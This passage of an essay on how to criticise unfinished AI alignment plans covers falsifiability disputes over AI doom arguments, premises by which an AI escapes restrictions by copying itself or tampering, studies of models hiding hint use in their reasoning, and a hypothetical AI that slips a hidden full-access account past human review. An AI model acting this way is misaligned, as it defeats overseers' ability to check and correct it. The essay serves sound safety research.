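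Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from current models, such as blackmail in a test scenario and regular cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do these things too, so the evidence fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, the behavior the book's theory would most naturally predict.

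These replies don't fit well with the main charge, because no evidence can count against a theory that is unfalsifiable. A better charge would be that the theory made a prediction and its defenders adjusted the theory when the prediction failed. That is Lakatos's complaint about degenerating programmes, and checking it would require dated predictions from before language models existed. The "human drives" theory also needs to rule something out, since people have done so many strange and terrible things that almost any misbehaviour would fit it. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, suggests one behaviour that may not fit, a fixation on spirals that several chatbots have shared.

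Barnett had made a similar charge in 2024, in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether it applied to him too. Barnett said it didn't, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years, though Kokotajlo considered his views similar to MIRI's but less extreme. Whether a prediction of catastrophe is testable therefore depends partly on how much detail the forecaster gives.

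Kokotajlo also argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If an optimist and a pessimist expect the same events until the last moment, neither can test their view against the other's before then, and calling the pessimist's view unfalsifiable is no reason to prefer the optimist's. Another commenter objected that the relation isn't symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he never will, but if he didn't, that wouldn't refute the claim that he will return someday. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is still slight evidence against the claim that he will.

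How much a few years without a catastrophe count against a theory depends on when the theory predicts one. If it spreads the probability of catastrophe evenly over the next 20 years, five years without one rule out a quarter of that probability, so f is 0.25. If it spreads the probability over 1,000 years, f is 0.005. When forecasters refuse to give any dates, their theories are almost impossible to test by waiting.

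Yudkowsky's defence is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Commenters gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict exactly when it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but said he had not seen a good reason to think AI is one of them. Physicists can trust their forecast because they have measured how quickly many similar atoms decay, but nobody has comparable data on how often civilizations survive building superintelligence.

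Successful early predictions would help only if other people would not have made them too. One commenter on a forum copy of the Mechanize essay argued that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for foreseeing that AI would exploit badly chosen rewards. In a 1998 paper, researchers had trained an AI to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

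Another commenter there replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical, and that asking for experiments misses the point. If someone can describe how a capable model might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry even if current models couldn't do it. This seems right, but it only shows that deception is possible, and a confident prediction that it will happen needs more support.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, explain why that support may be unavailable whether or not the danger is real. They take no position on the danger itself. Nobody should test the claim that powerful AI causes extinction by building it, so they ask what a theoretical model would need. They break the argument into four premises:

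- Any goal people specify for an AI will be imperfect.
- An imperfect goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its environment.
- Enough disruption would kill everyone.
- A powerful enough AI can get around restrictions on what it does.

A useful model has to represent what each premise is about. An action labelled "harm" isn't enough, for example, and the AI must have at least one way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or tampering with them. To prove anything with the model, experts must also be able to work out the AI's best strategy, which they can do for some versions of poker but not for a simulation of the whole world. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all these conditions may be too complicated to solve.

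Critics can still attack such arguments one premise at a time. Kovarik and colleagues imagine someone predicting that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will move before the rocket arrives. Even an inaccurate model can test this prediction, but it must include at least the Moon's movement, the Moon's size and the rocket's travel time. One reply in the comments on *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, an earlier version of the charge, recommended a report by Carlsmith that sets out the case for AI risk as a list of premises. S.K. says Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would fail if, for example, developers could align a superintelligence by testing weaker systems, or if alignment carried over easily from one system to the next. Researchers can partly test the second condition each time they train a stronger model.

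The charge is therefore a good objection to near-certainty about catastrophe, but a poor reason to dismiss the risk. Lawfare's review of the book similarly calls its thesis unproven, because the thesis depends on open questions such as how hard alignment is. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with Barnett and colleagues that a theory needs testable predictions about earlier systems. It still takes the risk seriously, but is wary of assigning a high probability to it. The same caution applies to near-certainty that advanced AI will be safe.

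### Holding failure stories to the same standard

A breaker's failure story can also be vague about whether it claims that something could happen or that it probably will. An experiment that turns out well hardly affects the first claim but can count heavily against the second. For example, the tests on "quirky" language models counted against the claim that training on easy questions will usually produce a human simulator, but a human simulator is still a possible result of training. Arguing that a failure is possible is therefore not enough to conclude that the plan will probably fail.

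Experiments meant to support failure stories need the same care. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed when Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was mostly a repeated request for an orange. The earlier researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and had not ruled out more ordinary explanations.

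Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming. In one experiment, researchers hinted at the answers to test questions. The hints often changed the model's answer, but its use of them showed up in its written reasoning only 20–30% of the time. The omissions may only mean that the written reasoning was never a full record of how the model reached its answer, though some people took them as a sign of deception.

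A better experiment would include both hints the model is allowed to use and hints it is forbidden to use. If the model is hiding something, it should leave out the forbidden hints more often, whereas if its reasoning is just incomplete, it should leave out both kinds at about the same rate. If a breaker commits to a prediction before seeing the results, the experiment can falsify their failure story.

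A danger can be real even if the experiments meant to show it are poor. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) also criticizes many studies for testing no hypothesis and for not clearly separating what a model can do from what it tends to do, but it concludes that the research points to concerning behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

### Abandoning an agenda does not refute it

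No experiment has settled whether either ELK or debate works, but researchers have stayed more interested in debate. New theorems about debate appeared in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and researchers first trained capable models with it in 2026. Interest in ELK has faded more, since ARC moved on after its contest, although others have kept testing ways to find out what a model knows.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from late 2024, Wentworth offered another reason why researchers leave some problems. He imagined two newcomers. Alice works on ELK for a few months, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small results, and keeps his funding. In Wentworth's view, Bob hasn't made progress on any problem that matters, but the field fills up with people like him because results are easier to see than importance.

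One reply called this criticism of both agendas far too confident. It argued that the worst-case objections don't rule out methods that work on real networks, just as the general difficulty of the travelling salesman problem doesn't rule out fast methods for special cases. It added that nobody would find such methods if everyone gave up at the first theoretical obstacle.

The reply is right that Alice's experience is only weak evidence about ELK. A failed search is also evidence, and in the model above, f is the chance that the search would have succeeded if a solution existed. If Alice had a 10% chance of finding an existing solution, her failure lowers the probability that one exists only from 0.3 to about 0.28. Bob's small results have the same weakness. They support debate only if he would have been less likely to get them if debate were a dead end.

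Researchers also leave agendas for reasons unrelated to whether the ideas are sound. *What just happened?* describes how alignment research became "pragmatic" in a way that helped the leading AI companies build more capable systems. Work that these companies could use may have drawn people away from slower theories that nobody had refuted. To judge an abandoned agenda, a newcomer should look for the last serious objection and check whether anyone answered it.

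### A procedure for critics

The cases suggest the following steps for a critic of an unfinished agenda:

1. Write down what the plan is, and ask its authors whether the description is right.
2. Choose a load-bearing claim and explain which completions depend on it.
3. Describe the smallest case in which the plan's stated assumptions hold and it still fails. Use numbers if possible, so that other people can check the case without trusting your judgement.
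4. Say whether you think this failure is merely possible or likely.
5. Say which completions survive the objection, and roughly what share of the plan's chances they hold.
6. Name a result that would make you withdraw the objection.
7. When the authors respond, check whether the new version exposes the plan to a test that the old one avoided.

The authors can make each step easier:

1. Keep one current description of the plan, and list the versions you have given up.
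2. Name the load-bearing claims yourself.
3. State your assumptions clearly enough for a critic to build a case that meets them.
4. Say whether you claim the plan is guaranteed to work or only likely to.
5. For each gap, describe at least one way you hope to fill it.
6. Name a result that would make you give up, with a date, and let someone else judge whether it has happened. Choose a result that people could actually obtain, unlike a refutation of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture.
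7. When you change the plan or stop working on it, say which objection you are answering, or that you are stopping for another reason.

These steps take time, and an agenda a few weeks old won't satisfy all of them. Newton's first models would have fallen short too. The steps matter more once people ask for large grants, and most when a developer intends to rely on the plan.

### An invented plan: approve only what people can check

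Suppose some researchers propose that an AI manage a company's software and explain every change it wants to make. A person checks each explanation, and the AI may make the change only if the explanation is correct. The researchers haven't defined "explanation" or said how they will train the AI to produce one.

A critic writes this down, confirms it with its authors, and finds that it depends on two claims. One is that a change is safe if a person has checked its explanation and found it correct. The other is that enough useful changes have explanations that people can check.

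The critic then attacks the safety claim with a hypothetical case. The AI proposes an update to the login page and explains that it fixes a flaw that lets strangers in. The reviewer confirms this. But the update also creates a hidden account with full access, which the explanation doesn't mention. The AI followed every rule, and the result is still a disaster. The critic claims only that this is possible, since nobody knows how often such an AI would do it.

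The objection defeats every completion in which an explanation only has to be correct, but not those in which it must cover everything the change does. If the critic gave the plan a 0.3 chance of working and attributed 80% of that to the first group, the plan's chance falls to about 0.08 after renormalizing.

A defender of the plan could reply that a "checkable" explanation was meant to be one that would reveal any harm. This retreat makes the plan safe by definition, but the reviewer still doesn't know which changes to approve.

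A better reply is to allow only changes short enough for the reviewer to read in full. This also claims less, but it is a repair because people can test it. Researchers could hide harmful functions in 100 short changes, mix them with 100 clean ones, and give one group of reviewers explanations that are true but leave out the harmful parts. A second group would see the same changes without explanations. If the second group caught more of the hidden functions, the explanations would be making reviewers less careful.

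Before the test, the proponents promise to give up this version if reviewers who are given explanations approve more than two of the 100 harmful changes, or if fewer than half of all useful changes are short enough to qualify. They set a date and ask an outside group to run the test. The critic agrees to withdraw the objection if reviewers approve none of the harmful changes, but only for AI systems no better at hiding functions than whoever wrote the test. Even that result would leave some doubt, because reviewers who miss 3% of such changes would still catch all 100 about one time in 20.

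Even if the reviewers catch all 100, the critic can object that two changes may be harmless separately but harmful together. One might let a backup program read customers' files, and the other might let it send files to an outside server. If the AI makes 300 changes a day, there are 44,850 pairs to check.

Suppose also that the company needs 1,000 useful changes a day and only those 300 are short enough. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes 100 hours, or about 13 reviewers working eight-hour days. The company could perhaps afford that, but 30% is below the agenda's own limit of half, so its proponents have to give up this version. They could still try one in which AI assistants help people check longer changes. Critics would then ask whether the assistants can find a flaw that the first AI has hidden, a question that researchers working on debate have been trying to answer since 2018.
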